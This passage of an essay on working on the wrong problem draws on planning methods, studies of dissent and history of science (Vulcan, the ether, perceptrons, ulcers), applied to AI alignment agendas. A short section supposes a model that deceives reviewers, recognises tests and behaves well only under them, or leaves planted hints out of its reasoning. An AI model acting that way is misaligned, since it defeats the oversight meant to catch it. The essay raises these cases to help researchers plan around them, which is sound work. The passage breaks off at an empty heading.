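5. Everyone proposes ways to settle what remains. Anything still in dispute becomes an issue for further research, and the organisers write down what is known about each issue and who will find out more.

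The grid sorts assumptions by importance and certainty. Important and certain assumptions become the "bedrock" of the plan. Important but uncertain ones may need research, and the group can probably drop the unimportant ones.

The important and uncertain corner is the obvious place to start looking for a wrong problem. But the bedrock corner is suspect too, because "certain" only means that the group feels certain. Kepler would surely have put the number of planets there. The fourth phase makes this worse, because an assumption that every group shares becomes a premise without debate. The first phase protects against this only if the organisers find groups that see the problem differently. A lab that forms four groups from its own RLHF team will learn very little from the procedure.

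### Load-bearing assumptions and signposts

RAND, a research institute that advises the US military, developed a method that relies less on how confident people feel. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder et al., 1993) defines an assumption as any assertion about the future that underlies a plan, whether or not it is true. Dewar and colleagues chose this definition because they worried most about judgements that had "ossified into 'facts'" in an organisation's thinking.

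Their method starts with a finished plan and has five steps. Planners first identify the important assumptions, then work out which of them are vulnerable. For each vulnerable one, they define signposts, shaping actions and hedging actions, in any order.

An assumption is important if the plan would have to change significantly without it. Dewar's later book, also titled *Assumption-Based Planning*, calls such assumptions load-bearing, which is a clearer term because the test doesn't depend on how much people care about the subject. For example, the US Army spent a great deal of money preparing to fight alongside allies, but its operations would stay the same if it fought alone, so the assumption that it would have allies was not load-bearing, while the assumption that its long-range weapons would work was. Dewar and colleagues found 23 assumptions in a draft of the Army's doctrine, eight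 of them implicit. Of the nine they published as examples, they judged in retrospect that only the implicit ones were arguably important.

An assumption is vulnerable if some plausible event would make it fail within the period the plan covers. A group can feel sure of an assumption and still describe an event that would overturn it, as long as it considers what could happen rather than trying to predict what will. To help people do this, RAND asked 16 experts, of whom 14 finished, to imagine that they had been asleep for 30 years. They could ask ten yes-or-no questions about the new world before guessing what the Army now did. Each question pointed to a change that might matter. Alignment researchers could use the same exercise with a shorter sleep. A researcher who imagined waking up in 2031, with ten questions to ask before resuming their old agenda, would probably not ask about the accuracy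 of their last reward model.

If the list is still too long, Dewar and colleagues suggest ranking the assumptions by risk, which is roughly an assumption's importance multiplied by the probability that it will fail in time to matter. They advise against cutting early, though, because the disappearance of the Soviet threat in Europe once looked like an obvious item to delete.

A signpost is an event or threshold that clearly indicates an assumption is becoming more or less vulnerable. In Dewar's example, a plan to eat dinner on a restaurant patio assumes good weather, so a forecast of rain that morning is a signpost. Phoning ahead to reserve the table is a shaping action, because it helps an assumption hold. Arranging to borrow a neighbour's car in case yours breaks down is a hedging action, because it prepares for an assumption to fail.

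Shell's planners used signposts when they considered building a platform for North Atlantic gas. The plan assumed that prices would stay high, which depended partly on an informal European agreement to take no more than 35 percent of the market's oil and gas from the Soviet Union. The planners reasoned that the limit would end if the Soviet Union opened up, and they named politicians and economists who might lead such a change, including Mikhail Gorbachev and the economist Abel Aganbegyan, whom Gorbachev later brought to Moscow as his chief economic adviser. The story is impressive, but people tend to retell stories like this because they came true.

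Making a signpost clear is the hard part. Dewar and colleagues say it should be unambiguous and hard to fake. The Army assumed, for example, that it would continue to play a primary role in keeping the world stable. If the United Nations stepped into a conflict instead, that would count against the assumption, but even several such cases would not settle it. The planners tried hard but failed to find a single event that would.

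### A grid for one agenda

Iterative alignment is a good candidate for this treatment because so many people work on it. Arb Research estimates more than 500 full-time staff, with funding from most of the industry. Its review also lists about a dozen assumptions behind the agenda, five of which appear in the grid below. The ratings and thresholds are illustrative, and a team using the method would have to argue over each one.

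| Assumption | If it were false | How secure it is | Signpost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress is smooth, so each model behaves much like the last | Lessons from testing one model would not carry over to the next | Uncertain | A harmful behaviour that never appeared in 10,000 tests of one model appears in over 1 percent of the same tests on its successor |
| Models can't deceive people well at the first attempt | Developers would have no clumsy attempts to catch and correct | Uncertain | A model with no practice at deception misleads trained reviewers in over 5 percent of tasks where the testers know the truth |
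| Training for wanted behaviour also removes unwanted behaviour | Models could get better ratings while doing more harm | Uncertain | Over two releases in a row, ratings rise and so does some harm that nobody trained against |
| Large language models might scale to artificial general intelligence | The effort would go into the wrong kind of system | Fairly secure | A system with no language model at its core beats the best language models at long software tasks |
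| A model's written reasoning shows what it is thinking | Developers would lose one check, but could still grade outputs | Insecure (the review says "maybe") | A planted hint changes the model's answers, and its reasoning leaves out the hint in over a quarter of cases |

The assumption about written reasoning is the least secure, but less depends on it than on the others, because developers can train a model on its outputs without reading its reasoning. Much depends on the assumption about language models, but it looks fairly safe. The first three assumptions therefore rank highest.

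The signpost for deception is flawed because the model being tested might send false signals, as Dewar and colleagues worried an opponent might. A model that can deceive skilled reviewers at the first attempt may also be able to recognise a test and behave well in it, so the signpost could be least likely to reveal a problem when the assumption has failed most badly. Testers can avoid relying on the model's word by using tasks where they already know the truth, but this doesn't help if the model deceives only in real work. A team that relies on this assumption should therefore treat a clean result as weak evidence and put more of its effort into hedging.

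Hedging in this case means preparing now for a model that deceives well. Control research could serve as the hedge, since it assumes that the model is working against its developers. Shaping is easier to illustrate with the last row. Developers who want written reasoning to stay informative could agree not to punish a model for what it writes there, since punishment would give it a reason to write something else.

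Some assumptions on the review's list are hard to turn into signposts. One is that models learn a "fundamentally humanish ontology", meaning they divide the world into roughly the same concepts as people do. A model might apply the concept of harm as people would in every case tested so far, and still differ on the next. Leaving the signpost blank is more honest than inventing one, and the people in charge of the agenda can then see that they would get no warning if the assumption were false.

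### Whether arranged disagreement helps

All these methods need people to disagree, and researchers have compared two ways of arranging that disagreement. In devil's advocacy, someone attacks the group's plan. In dialectical inquiry, someone also proposes a rival plan based on different assumptions, much as the groups do in assumption surfacing.

Dialectical inquiry and devil's advocacy both appear to work better than seeking consensus. Fjermestad (2019), in *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making*, reviews 52 studies that followed Mason's first one in 1969, and cites 1986 work by Schweiger and colleagues among the evidence that both methods can improve decisions. Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision‐making*, found that groups using either method produced better recommendations and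 assumptions than their average member, while groups that sought consensus did not. Dialectical inquiry groups also outdid their best member on both measures, but devil's advocacy groups did so only on recommendations.

It is less clear which method is better. Valacich and Schwenk (1995), in *Devil′s advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, found that devil's advocacy groups considered more alternatives and chose a better recommendation than dialectical inquiry groups or groups that relied on an expert's advice. Fjermestad found that the experiments overall also favoured devil's advocacy, but that the case and field studies supported dialectical inquiry. This may be because most of the people in the experiments were students, whereas the field studies involved practising managers with someone in charge. Case studies may also make whichever method they describe look better than it is, since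 they rarely show what the same company would have decided without it. Schwenk (1989), in *A meta‐analysis on the comparative effectiveness of devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry*, pooled a set of studies statistically and reached different conclusions from an earlier review of the same studies.

Stone, Sivitanides and Magro (1994) ran the experiment closest to ranking assumptions, reported in *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*. They gave 25 groups an ill-structured planning task and assigned each group one of the two methods. They also grouped people by cognitive complexity, which is roughly how many distinctions someone draws when thinking about an issue. The devil's advocacy groups produced better assumptions but took longer. When their members had low complexity, they also produced worse recommendations than the other groups, and a few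 people did more of the talking. There were only about six groups for each combination of method and complexity level, so one or two unusual groups could have changed the results substantially.

### Sincere and role-played dissent

Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at Berkeley, doubted that pretended dissent had the benefits of real dissent. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes two of her experiments. In the first, four people sat at a partitioned table and discussed an injury case by computer. They had to agree on compensation, and pretesting had shown that everyone would favour a low figure. Each person saw arguments that the experimenters had written in advance. In some groups, one member appeared to argue for a high figure out of conviction. In others, that member made the same arguments after the experimenter had asked them to play devil's advocate.

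Afterwards, the participants listed their thoughts. Those who had faced a sincere dissenter considered both sides, while those who had faced a devil's advocate produced more thoughts in favour of their original position.

The second experiment, in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001), compared sincere dissent with three kinds of devil's advocate: one whose real opinion nobody knew, one known to disagree with the assigned position and one known to agree with it. All four followed the same script through eight rounds of discussion about a management problem. Only the sincere dissenter led people to come up with more and better solutions. The advocates assigned by the experimenter had no significant effect, even when the group knew that the advocate agreed with the position.

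Other researchers have found something similar without scripts. *Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002) reports an experiment with 201 employees and managers in groups of three. Groups whose members really preferred different options were less prone to look only for information that supported their favourite, and real disagreement worked better than appointing a devil's advocate. *Group decision making in hidden profile situations*, by Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, describes a hiring decision given to 135 groups of three, who could identify the best of four candidates only by pooling what they knew. Prior disagreement helped them do it.

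These results conflict less than they first appear to. The planning experiments mostly compare a devil's advocate with consensus or an expert's advice, and the advocate does better. Advocates do worse when compared with people who sincerely disagree. Nemeth's advocates, however, didn't improve the solutions at all, which is harder to explain. This may be because they only typed lines into a discussion, whereas the formal methods take a group through a full critique of its plan.

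An alignment team would do well to invite someone who already holds a rival formulation. A group that trains reward models would probably learn more from an afternoon with a control researcher than from a colleague pretending to be one, and alignment researchers disagree enough that such people are easy to find. If everyone available agrees, the nearest substitute may be a long written case against the decision. Nemeth, interviewed by Schlitz in *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, describes how staff at the investment firm Finchwood Capital choose a stock, spend several days writing a case against that choice, and then answer questions about what they wrote. Nemeth thinks this is about as close to sincere dissent as a group can get, but offers that as an opinion, not an experimental result.

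### Evidence for the methods themselves

None of these experiments measured whether a group had found the right problem. The researchers supplied the task, then scored the thoughts, assumptions or recommendations that participants produced. The case for using structured dissent against Type III errors is therefore indirect.

There is even less evidence for the larger procedures. Dunn, who has promoted problem structuring for decades, calls the lack of efforts to test it a conspicuous gap and describes the existing findings as equivocal or conflicting. One difficulty is that researchers haven't agreed on what counts as structuring a problem well, so they have nothing to score. Cummings and Nickerson (2024), in *A Protocol Mechanism for Solving the "Right" Strategic Problem*, still find little research that offers theory-based ways to make Type III errors less likely. They propose their own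 protocol and illustrate it with a single case.

Dewar and colleagues are equally open about their method. They say that nothing done in the short term can prove that a planning method works, and that the more general test is whether planners find it useful. That is a weak test, because people can be satisfied with an answer to the wrong problem, as Kimball's engineer and statistician were with the reprint on truncated distributions.

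Researchers could run a better test, at least on a small scale. They could collect cases in which people now agree that the original problem was the wrong one, remove any information that came out later, and give the files to several teams. Half the teams would fill in an importance and certainty grid, and half would discuss the case however they liked. The researchers would then compare how often each half identified the assumption that failed. Some files should cover cases where the original problem was sound, so that teams couldn't do well by calling every problem wrong. Kimball's corrosion study would make a good first file. It would include the nineteen numbers and the request for a mean and variance, but leave out the second conversation.

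## Telling from repeated failure whether the problem is wrong

Suppose the bank's engineers build the lie-detecting probe and it misses its target of 95 percent. They clean the labels, try a larger classifier and read a different part of the model, but it still misses. After five failed attempts, one engineer thinks they are working on the wrong problem and another thinks the problem is hard and needs more time, and both can cite the same failures as evidence.

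### Why a failure doesn't locate the error

The French physicist Pierre Duhem described this difficulty in *Physical Theory and Experiment*. A physicist can't derive a prediction from one hypothesis alone, and must also assume other theories, including theories about how the instruments work. If the prediction fails, the hypothesis or at least one of the other theories is false, but the failure doesn't show which.

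Newton, for example, thought that light consists of tiny projectiles, which nearby matter attracts and repels. Together with several other assumptions, this implies that light travels faster in water than in air. Léon Foucault found that it travels more slowly in water. François Arago, who had proposed the experiment, seems to have thought such a result would refute the projectile theory for good. Duhem disagreed. The result showed that something in Newton's system was wrong, but physicists who cared enough could probably have built another projectile theory that fitted it. Duhem compares the physicist to a doctor. A watchmaker can take a stopped watch apart and examine each wheel, but a doctor has to work out which organ is at fault from symptoms that affect the whole body.

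The bank's engineers are somewhere in between. They can check the labels by hand or test the classifier on a small model in which they planted the signal, but they can't separately test the assumption that customers are misled because the chatbot states falsehoods.

Someone can always save a favourite hypothesis by blaming another assumption, but after a while this may become silly. Duhem thought so too, and Laudan opens *Demystifying Underdetermination* with a remark of his to that effect. It is hard to say when that point has been reached. Still, Laudan complains that people who use arguments like Duhem's confuse what is logically possible with what is reasonable.

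### One explanation, two planets

The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier used the same explanation twice, and it was right once. In the 1840s, Uranus was straying from its calculated path. Le Verrier assumed that Newton's law of gravity was correct and that an unknown planet was pulling Uranus off course. He calculated the planet's position and, according to Astronomy's *March 11, 1811* (2026), published it in June 1846. French astronomers showed little interest, so he wrote to Johann Galle in Berlin. Galle received the letter on 23 September and found Neptune that night, within a degree of the calculated position.

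Le Verrier then returned to Mercury. The point of its orbit closest to the Sun, called the perihelion, slowly moves around the Sun. In 1859 he reported that the pull of the other planets accounted for 527 arcseconds of this movement per century, but that the perihelion moved 38 arcseconds more. Simon Newcomb corrected the excess to 43 arcseconds in 1882. An arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree, so the unexplained movement takes over 8,000 years to add up to one degree.

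Le Verrier again suggested unseen matter, this time inside Mercury's orbit. PBS's *The Ninth Planet That Wasn't* quotes him as proposing "a planet, or if one prefers a group of smaller planets". William Sheehan and Tony Misch, whose history of the episode Ridpath (2016) introduces in *From the Editor*, write that Le Verrier at first thought a single planet improbable. It would need roughly Mercury's mass and would outshine Mercury, so someone should already have seen it during an eclipse. He changed his mind after a country doctor, Edmond Lescarbault, reported a small dark spot crossing the Sun. Le Verrier questioned him at his house, came away convinced, calculated an orbit and named the planet Vulcan.

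Nobody reliably saw Vulcan again, though astronomers looked for it at eclipses until 1908. In November 1915, Albert Einstein calculated from his new theory of gravity, general relativity, that Mercury's perihelion should move an extra 43 arcseconds a century without any unseen matter. Like Kepler's question about the six planets, the question "What unseen body is pulling on Mercury?" had a false presupposition, even though the same question about Uranus had correctly presupposed that an unseen body existed.

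### Anomalies, new predictions and solved problems

Philosophers of science have proposed several ways to tell such cases apart. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), Thomas Kuhn argued that scientists don't reject a paradigm, the shared framework they work within, just because they meet anomalies, which are results that don't fit it. They treat an anomaly as a puzzle and blame whoever fails to solve it rather than the paradigm. A crisis begins when anomalies accumulate, or when the best people fail for a long time to solve one. Rival versions of the theory then multiply, and scientists become willing to try anything and start arguing about fundamentals. Even then, they keep the old paradigm until they have another to replace it.

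These signs show how a community feels, and a community can be calm while working on the wrong problem. Around 1880, most astronomers regarded Mercury's orbit as one unsolved problem among many in a very successful theory, so an observer waiting for a crisis would have had no warning.

Imre Lakatos wanted a test that didn't depend on anyone's mood. His essay in *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge* (1970), which he edited with Alan Musgrave, judges a whole series of theories, which he calls a research programme. The programme has a hard core that its supporters refuse to give up, such as Newton's laws, and a protective belt of other assumptions that they adjust when a prediction fails. Each adjustment produces a new theory in the series. The programme is:

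- **theoretically progressive** if each new theory predicts some fact that people would not otherwise have expected;
- **empirically progressive** if some of those predictions also turn out to be true;
- **degenerating** if it fails either condition.

Lakatos illustrates the danger with an imaginary astronomer who finds a small planet off course. The astronomer suggests that a second planet is disturbing it, but a new telescope doesn't reveal one. The astronomer then suggests that a cloud of dust hides the second planet, and when a satellite doesn't detect the cloud, that a magnetic field upset the satellite's instruments. Finding the planet, the cloud or the field would have been a triumph for Newton's theory, but none of the failed searches is counted against it.

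By this test, proposing an unseen planet to explain Uranus's orbit was progressive, because it led Galle to discover Neptune. Proposing Vulcan to explain Mercury's orbit was theoretically progressive, since it implied that astronomers would see a planet during eclipses or crossing the Sun, but they didn't. In 1896, Hugo von Seeliger attributed the anomaly in Mercury's orbit to small particles around the Sun instead. Newcomb was satisfied with this explanation, but Sheehan and Misch think it did little more than hide the problem.

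Whether a research programme is degenerating depends on what counts as the programme. The attempt to explain Mercury's orbit by unseen matter was degenerating, while Newtonian astronomy as a whole was succeeding. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) reports that Lakatos thought astronomers were right to keep Newton's theory, even though it turned out to be wrong. Defenders of an alignment agenda can likewise point to the success of machine learning, while critics point to the one question that has seen no progress, so it helps if both sides first agree on what they are judging.

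Many alignment agendas also make few surprising predictions, because they aim to build something. An earlier version of Lakatos's idea, which he used against the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, suits them better. Carnap set out to show how evidence partly confirms scientific theories. Each attempt raised smaller problems, and solving those raised smaller ones still, until he was writing technical papers about drawing coloured balls from an urn. Lakatos objected that people in this position may end up solving only problems they created themselves. Scientists often do have to start with toy cases, as Carnap might have replied, but someone should then be able to say how results about urns help explain the confirmation of scientific theories. The bank's engineers could test their own list of open problems by asking how many would still matter to a customer if nobody had ever tried to build a probe.

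*In Praise of Truth and Substantive Rationality*, a commentary on Laudan's *Progress and Its Problems*, summarises his view that science aims to solve empirical and conceptual problems. Laudan judges a theory by the number and importance of the problems it solves, minus the anomalies and conceptual difficulties it produces. On this view, a problem that nobody has solved counts little against a theory, but it counts heavily once a rival solves it. The anomaly in Mercury's orbit therefore hardly damaged Newton's theory in 1880 but damaged it badly in 1915, when general relativity explained it.

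Laudan's most useful suggestion for a research team is to separate accepting an approach from pursuing it. Someone can reasonably rely on the approach with the best record while working on a newer one that is solving problems faster. But comparing approaches by the problems they solve requires people to decide how important each problem is. If an agenda's own members decide this, they may repeat the mistake they made in formulating their problem.

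### What an observer could have known in 1880

An astronomer reviewing the evidence in 1880 would have had Le Verrier's figure of 38 arcseconds and good reason to believe the discrepancy was real. Observers had looked for Vulcan at the eclipses of 1860, 1868 and 1869 without finding it. James Craig Watson, an American astronomer, had also watched the Sun when Le Verrier expected Vulcan to cross it, and seen nothing.

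During the eclipse of July 1878, Watson saw two reddish stars near the Sun from Wyoming and decided that at least one was a new planet. Lewis Swift also reported a strange star from Denver, which seemed to confirm Watson's sighting. But after the two men corrected the positions they had recorded, their sightings no longer matched. Christian Peters, a rival of Watson's, pointed out that Watson had marked the positions in pencil on cardboard circles, in a hurry and in poor light. Peters concluded that Watson had seen two well-known stars in the constellation Cancer.

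The case against a single planet was therefore already strong, and Le Verrier's own argument strengthened it, since a planet of that mass so close to the Sun should have been hard to miss. Edward Holden searched again in 1883 and declared the matter settled.

The case against unseen matter in general was much weaker, because a ring of small bodies might escape every search. But astronomers could test for such matter without seeing it. Le Verrier knew that it had to move Mercury's perihelion without noticeably disturbing the tilt of Mercury's orbit or the motions of Venus and Earth, which left fewer arrangements to consider.

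The first definite version of a correct formulation can fail too. The astronomer could also have written down the rival formulation that perhaps nothing is missing and the law of gravity is slightly wrong. This was correct, but its early record was worse. In Newton's law, gravity weakens with the square of the distance. In 1894, Asaph Hall proposed changing the exponent from 2 to 2.00000016, which would account for Mercury's motion. Other astronomers realised almost at once that this gave the wrong motion for the Moon. Someone comparing the two formulations in 1896 might well have preferred Seeliger's particles, as Newcomb did.

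So the observer in 1880 had good grounds for giving up on Vulcan, some for doubting unseen matter, and very little reason to give up on Newton's theory of gravity. The observer couldn't have weighed general relativity against these options, because nobody had thought of it yet.

Hall's attempt also helps to explain why Einstein's counted for so much. Hall chose his exponent to fit Mercury's motion, whereas Einstein's finished theory contained no number that he could adjust to get the answer. Lakatos originally gave a theory credit only for predicting facts that people didn't already know, which would have excluded Mercury's motion. His colleague Elie Zahar proposed counting a known fact as well, provided that nobody had designed the theory to explain it. That doesn't quite fit Einstein, who told a friend in 1907 that he hoped to explain Mercury's perihelion. Researchers who explain away an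 old failure can ask whether they, like Hall, had something they could adjust to fit it.

### An illustrative calculation

A calculation with invented numbers shows how slowly ordinary failures add up to evidence that a formulation is wrong. The engineers' formulation is right if customers form false beliefs mostly because the chatbot states falsehoods, and wrong if the chatbot misleads them mostly by omission. The engineers start with a probability of 0.3 that their formulation is wrong. Probes are hard to build, so an attempt fails with probability 0.8 even if the formulation is right. If it is wrong, the probability of failure is 0.98, because the chatbot produces few falsehoods for the probe to learn from.

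Bayes' theorem gives the new odds that the formulation is wrong (*W*) rather than right (*R*) after some evidence *E*:

$$\frac{P(W \mid E)}{P(R \mid E)} = \frac{P(W)}{P(R)} \times \frac{P(E \mid W)}{P(E \mid R)}$$

The starting odds are 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. Each failure multiplies them by 0.98/0.8, or 1.225. Five failures in a row multiply them by about 2.76, giving odds of 1.18, or a probability of about 0.54, which still leaves the engineers close to even odds.

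Now suppose the engineers instead take old conversations, correct every false statement by hand, and show the corrected versions to new customers. This imitates a perfect probe, so it tests the formulation without requiring them to build one. If at least half of the false beliefs remain, the engineers have probably been working on the wrong problem. Suppose that result has a probability of 0.6 if the formulation is wrong and 0.05 if it is right. Seeing it would multiply the starting odds that the formulation is wrong by 12, raising the probability from 0.3 to about 0.84. Without this test, it would take 13 failed probes to raise the probability above that.

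| Evidence | Probability of this evidence if the formulation is wrong | Probability if it is right | New probability that the formulation is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| One failed probe | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.34 |
| Five failed probes, independent of one another | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.54 |
| Five failed probes that were bound to fail or succeed together | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.34 |
| At least half the false beliefs survive correction | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.84 |
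| Fewer than half survive | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.15 |

The engineers should therefore look for results that would differ depending on which formulation is right. A test for such a result is useful whichever way it comes out, as the last two rows show. Likewise, the eclipse searches were good tests for a large planet, which observers would probably have seen if it existed, but poor tests for a ring of small bodies, because the sky would have looked empty with or without one.

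The third row shows why counting failures can mislead. If all five probes were trained on the same badly labelled sentences, the last four failures provide almost no evidence beyond the first.

Failures may also carry no information. The calculation assumes that a wrong formulation makes the probe harder to build. If the chatbot told plenty of lies but did most of its harm by omission, the probe would be no harder to build, and failed attempts to build it would leave the probability at 0.3. A wrong formulation can even produce solutions that work, as when drugs that reduced stomach acid healed ulcers while doctors overlooked the bacterium that caused most of them.

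The numbers for "wrong" are the hardest to defend, because a formulation can be wrong in many ways and each would make different results likely. The engineers could assign 0.6 because they had a specific alternative in mind, omission. An astronomer in 1880 who merely suspected that Newton's law was wrong had no replacement theory to calculate from.

### What the failures have in common

Repeated failures are more informative when the attempts have little in common except the assumption under suspicion. If the attempts use different data, tools and people, a fault in any one of these can't explain all the failures. For example, physicists who varied their experiments but kept assuming that the ether existed repeatedly failed to detect the Earth's motion through it.

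In the nineteenth century, physicists thought light was a wave in the ether, a medium that filled space. Augustin Fresnel thought Earth moved through an ether at rest, so there should be an ether wind at its surface. According to George Stokes, Earth dragged the nearby ether along, so there should be no wind at ground level. Albert Michelson looked for the wind in 1881, found far less than he expected, and announced that the theory of a stationary ether was wrong. Hendrik Lorentz then showed that Michelson had miscalculated, and that Fresnel's theory predicted only half the effect Michelson had looked for.

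Michelson and Edward Morley repeated the experiment more precisely in 1887 and again found almost nothing. Lorentz suggested that objects change size as they move through the ether, which would hide the wind, but admitted that he couldn't test this. In 1897 Michelson tried at altitude, where even Stokes's theory predicted a wind. When he found none, he gave up Stokes's theory and accepted Fresnel's with Lorentz's addition.

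Michelson was doing what the calculation recommends, since he chose results on which two theories disagreed. But both theories assumed an ether, so he could only learn from the comparison which kind of ether to believe in. Einstein's special theory of relativity, published in 1905, did not need an ether. Lakatos says that physicists came to see the 1887 experiment as a great negative result only about twenty-five years later.

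Lakatos mentions another sign of trouble. A false assumption can make careful measurements contradict each other. Michelson's 1887 experiment seemed to show that there was no ether wind at Earth's surface, while the slight shift in the apparent positions of stars as Earth moves seemed to show that there was. When good measurements conflict like this, it helps to list the assumptions everyone used to interpret them. For the bank, this might happen if the probe, a human audit and a fact-checking program all found the chatbot truthful, while surveys kept finding customers who misunderstood their overdraft fees. All three checks assume that a misleading answer contains a false statement.

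### Whether the tests work only in hindsight

Lakatos's friend Paul Feyerabend thought the test was useless when people needed it. Lakatos allowed a degenerating programme to recover, so it might do well after a bad decade. Without a time limit, the test never gives anyone a reason to stop. But any time limit is open to the complaint Lakatos made against hastier tests. As Feyerabend put it, "if you are permitted to wait, why not wait a little longer?"

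Lakatos replied that he was appraising programmes and wasn't advising scientists or funders. He said people could carry on with a degenerating programme as long as they were honest about its record. Feyerabend answered that having a standard no one can use to decide what to do is hard to distinguish from having no standard.

Lakatos's own circle provided an example of the danger. In 1974 Peter Urbach, encouraged by Lakatos, argued that explaining differences between groups' average IQ scores by environment was a degenerating programme, at least compared with explaining them by heredity. Thirteen years later, James Flynn reported that scores had risen greatly from one generation to the next. Heredity couldn't explain this, because the higher scorers were the children and grandchildren of the lower scorers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says this put the environmental programme in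 the lead.

Even when formulations predict different results, a test between them can come too early. In August 1914, an American expedition went to Kiev to photograph an eclipse with a camera that astronomers had built to find Vulcan. They wanted to check Einstein's prediction that the Sun's gravity would bend starlight by 0.85 arcseconds, but clouds covered the Sun. Einstein's finished theory of 1915 doubled the figure to 1.7, which British astronomers confirmed in 1919. If the sky had been clear in 1914, the expedition might have found twice the bending that Einstein had predicted and counted it against a theory he had not yet finished.

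Neural networks are the best-known false alarm in AI. In the late 1950s, Frank Rosenblatt developed perceptrons, simple networks that learned to classify things by adjusting the weights on their inputs. In 1969, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a book of proofs about what such networks could not do. The simplest example is "exclusive or", which requires the network to answer yes only when exactly one of two inputs is on.

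A network with a single layer of weights answers yes when

$$w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 > t$$

where each input *x* is 1 when on and 0 when off, the *w*s are the weights and *t* is a threshold. It has to answer no when both inputs are off, so *t* can't be negative. It has to answer yes when either input is on alone, so each weight must be greater than *t*. Their sum is then greater than 2*t*, and therefore greater than *t*, so the network also answers yes when both inputs are on, which is wrong. No amount of training can fix this.

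A network with a second layer can tell whether exactly one of two inputs is on. One unit detects whether at least one input is on, another detects whether both are, and the output is yes when the first unit is active and the second is not. Minsky and Papert knew about networks with more layers. They suspected that studying them would lead nowhere, but called checking this an important research problem. Interest and funding declined over the following years, and historians disagree about how much their book contributed. In 1986, David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation, a practical way to train several layers. Today's leading AI systems are neural networks with many layers.

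Someone applying Lakatos's test in 1975 would probably have called neural networks a degenerating programme. They would have been more cautious if they had asked what the failures had in common. The failed networks shared two assumptions: that a machine could learn by adjusting its connections, and that one layer of adjustable connections was enough. The exclusive-or proof refuted the second assumption but not the first. Anyone who read the proof carefully in 1969 could have seen this without hindsight, so Feyerabend's objection has less force here. But nobody could have learned from the proof whether deeper networks would be practical to train, or how long it would take to find out.

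## When working solutions hide a mistaken problem

The exclusive-or proof gave researchers a failure to explain, but when a solution works, people have much less reason to look for a mistake in the problem. Ulcer patients recovered when doctors reduced their stomach acid, so few doctors asked whether acid was the right thing to treat. The Japanese Navy got rid of beriberi, a disease of the nerves and heart, with a diet whose inventor misunderstood why it worked. For more than two decades, researchers linked particular genes to depression, but a large test confirmed almost none of those links.

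### Ulcers that healed and came back

Peptic ulcers are open sores in the lining of the stomach or the duodenum, just below it. In 1910 Karl Schwarz summed up the usual view of them as "no acid, no ulcer". Lester Dragstedt later showed that high acidity alone could cause ulcers, and helped introduce vagotomy, an operation that cuts the nerve responsible for acid secretion. According to *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease* (Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann, 2021), vagotomy remained the most reliable treatment until the late 1970s. Drugs such as ranitidine then reduced acid without surgery. The question of how to reduce the acid in a patient's stomach had several good answers, and ulcers healed.

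Duodenal ulcers came back when patients stopped taking acid-lowering drugs, which suggested that the drugs were treating the wrong problem. *Is Helicobacter pylori Infection the Primary Cause of Duodenal Ulceration* explains why the ulcers returned. Most people with duodenal ulcers also have a bacterial infection, and lowering the acid leaves both the infection and the inflamed lining in place.

Pathologists had seen curved bacteria in the stomach since the 1870s but dismissed them as contaminants. In 1954 an American gastroenterologist named Palmer examined the stomach linings of 1,180 people, about a fifth of them healthy, and found no bacteria. His method was unsuitable for detecting spiral bacteria. Palmer cited a paper by Freedberg and Barron that warned about the stain he used.

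Most researchers seem to have dropped the bacterial theory of ulcers before Palmer published anything, although Palmer's study is usually blamed for ending it. The philosopher Kevin Zollman used the usual account to illustrate a model of how scientists share results. Radomski and colleagues checked that account against 162 English-language papers on the causes of ulcers from 1943 to 1953. Only four mentioned bacteria as a possible cause, while 145 mentioned acid, though the sample omits work in other languages. Radomski and colleagues don't claim to know exactly why researchers dropped the theory, but they point to the success of treatments that reduced acid, earlier bacterial studies that nobody could repeat, and a fashion for blaming stress. If they are right, decades of satisfactory treatment did more to hide the error than one bad experiment did.

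In 1979, the pathologist Robin Warren noticed curved bacteria in stomach biopsies that tended to appear where the lining was inflamed, according to *Managing dangerous liaisons*. In 1984, he and Barry Marshall reported these bacteria in patients with gastritis and ulcers, and proposed that the bacterium now called *Helicobacter pylori* caused the inflammation. The first reaction was great scepticism, according to *Helicobacter pylori-Induced Chronic Gastritis and Assessing Risks for Gastric Cancer*.

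Finding a bacterium next to an ulcer doesn't show which came first. Treatment gave better evidence, but the early results were ambiguous. Drugs containing bismuth made ulcers less likely to return, and bismuth might do this either by killing the bacteria or by protecting the lining. *Effect of ranitidine and amoxicillin plus metronidazole* (1993) reports a trial that avoided this ambiguity by using antibiotics with no direct effect on the lining. All 104 patients had the infection and a history of recurring duodenal ulcers, and all took ranitidine for six or ten weeks. Half also took two antibiotics for the first 12 days, and the other half took placebos.

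| | Ranitidine and antibiotics | Ranitidine and placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Ulcer healed after six weeks | 48 of 52 (92%) | 39 of 52 (75%) |
| Ulcer returned within 12 months of healing | 4 of 50 (8%) | 42 of 49 (86%) |

At six weeks, ranitidine had healed the ulcers of three-quarters of the placebo group. A doctor who stopped looking then would have concluded that the drug worked, but a year later nearly all of those patients had another ulcer. The researchers also compared patients by whether the infection had cleared. Ulcers returned in 1 of the 46 patients whose infection had cleared and 45 of the 53 whose infection had not. These two groups were not randomised, but the result agrees closely with the randomised comparison.

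More than seventy years passed between Schwarz's slogan and Marshall and Warren's paper. The slogan was partly right, because acid does some of the damage. About half the world's population carries the bacterium, but fewer than one person in ten ever gets a duodenal ulcer, so infection can't be the whole explanation. Reducing acid was the right problem to work on for healing an existing ulcer but the wrong one for keeping ulcers from coming back.

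### A diet that worked for the wrong reason

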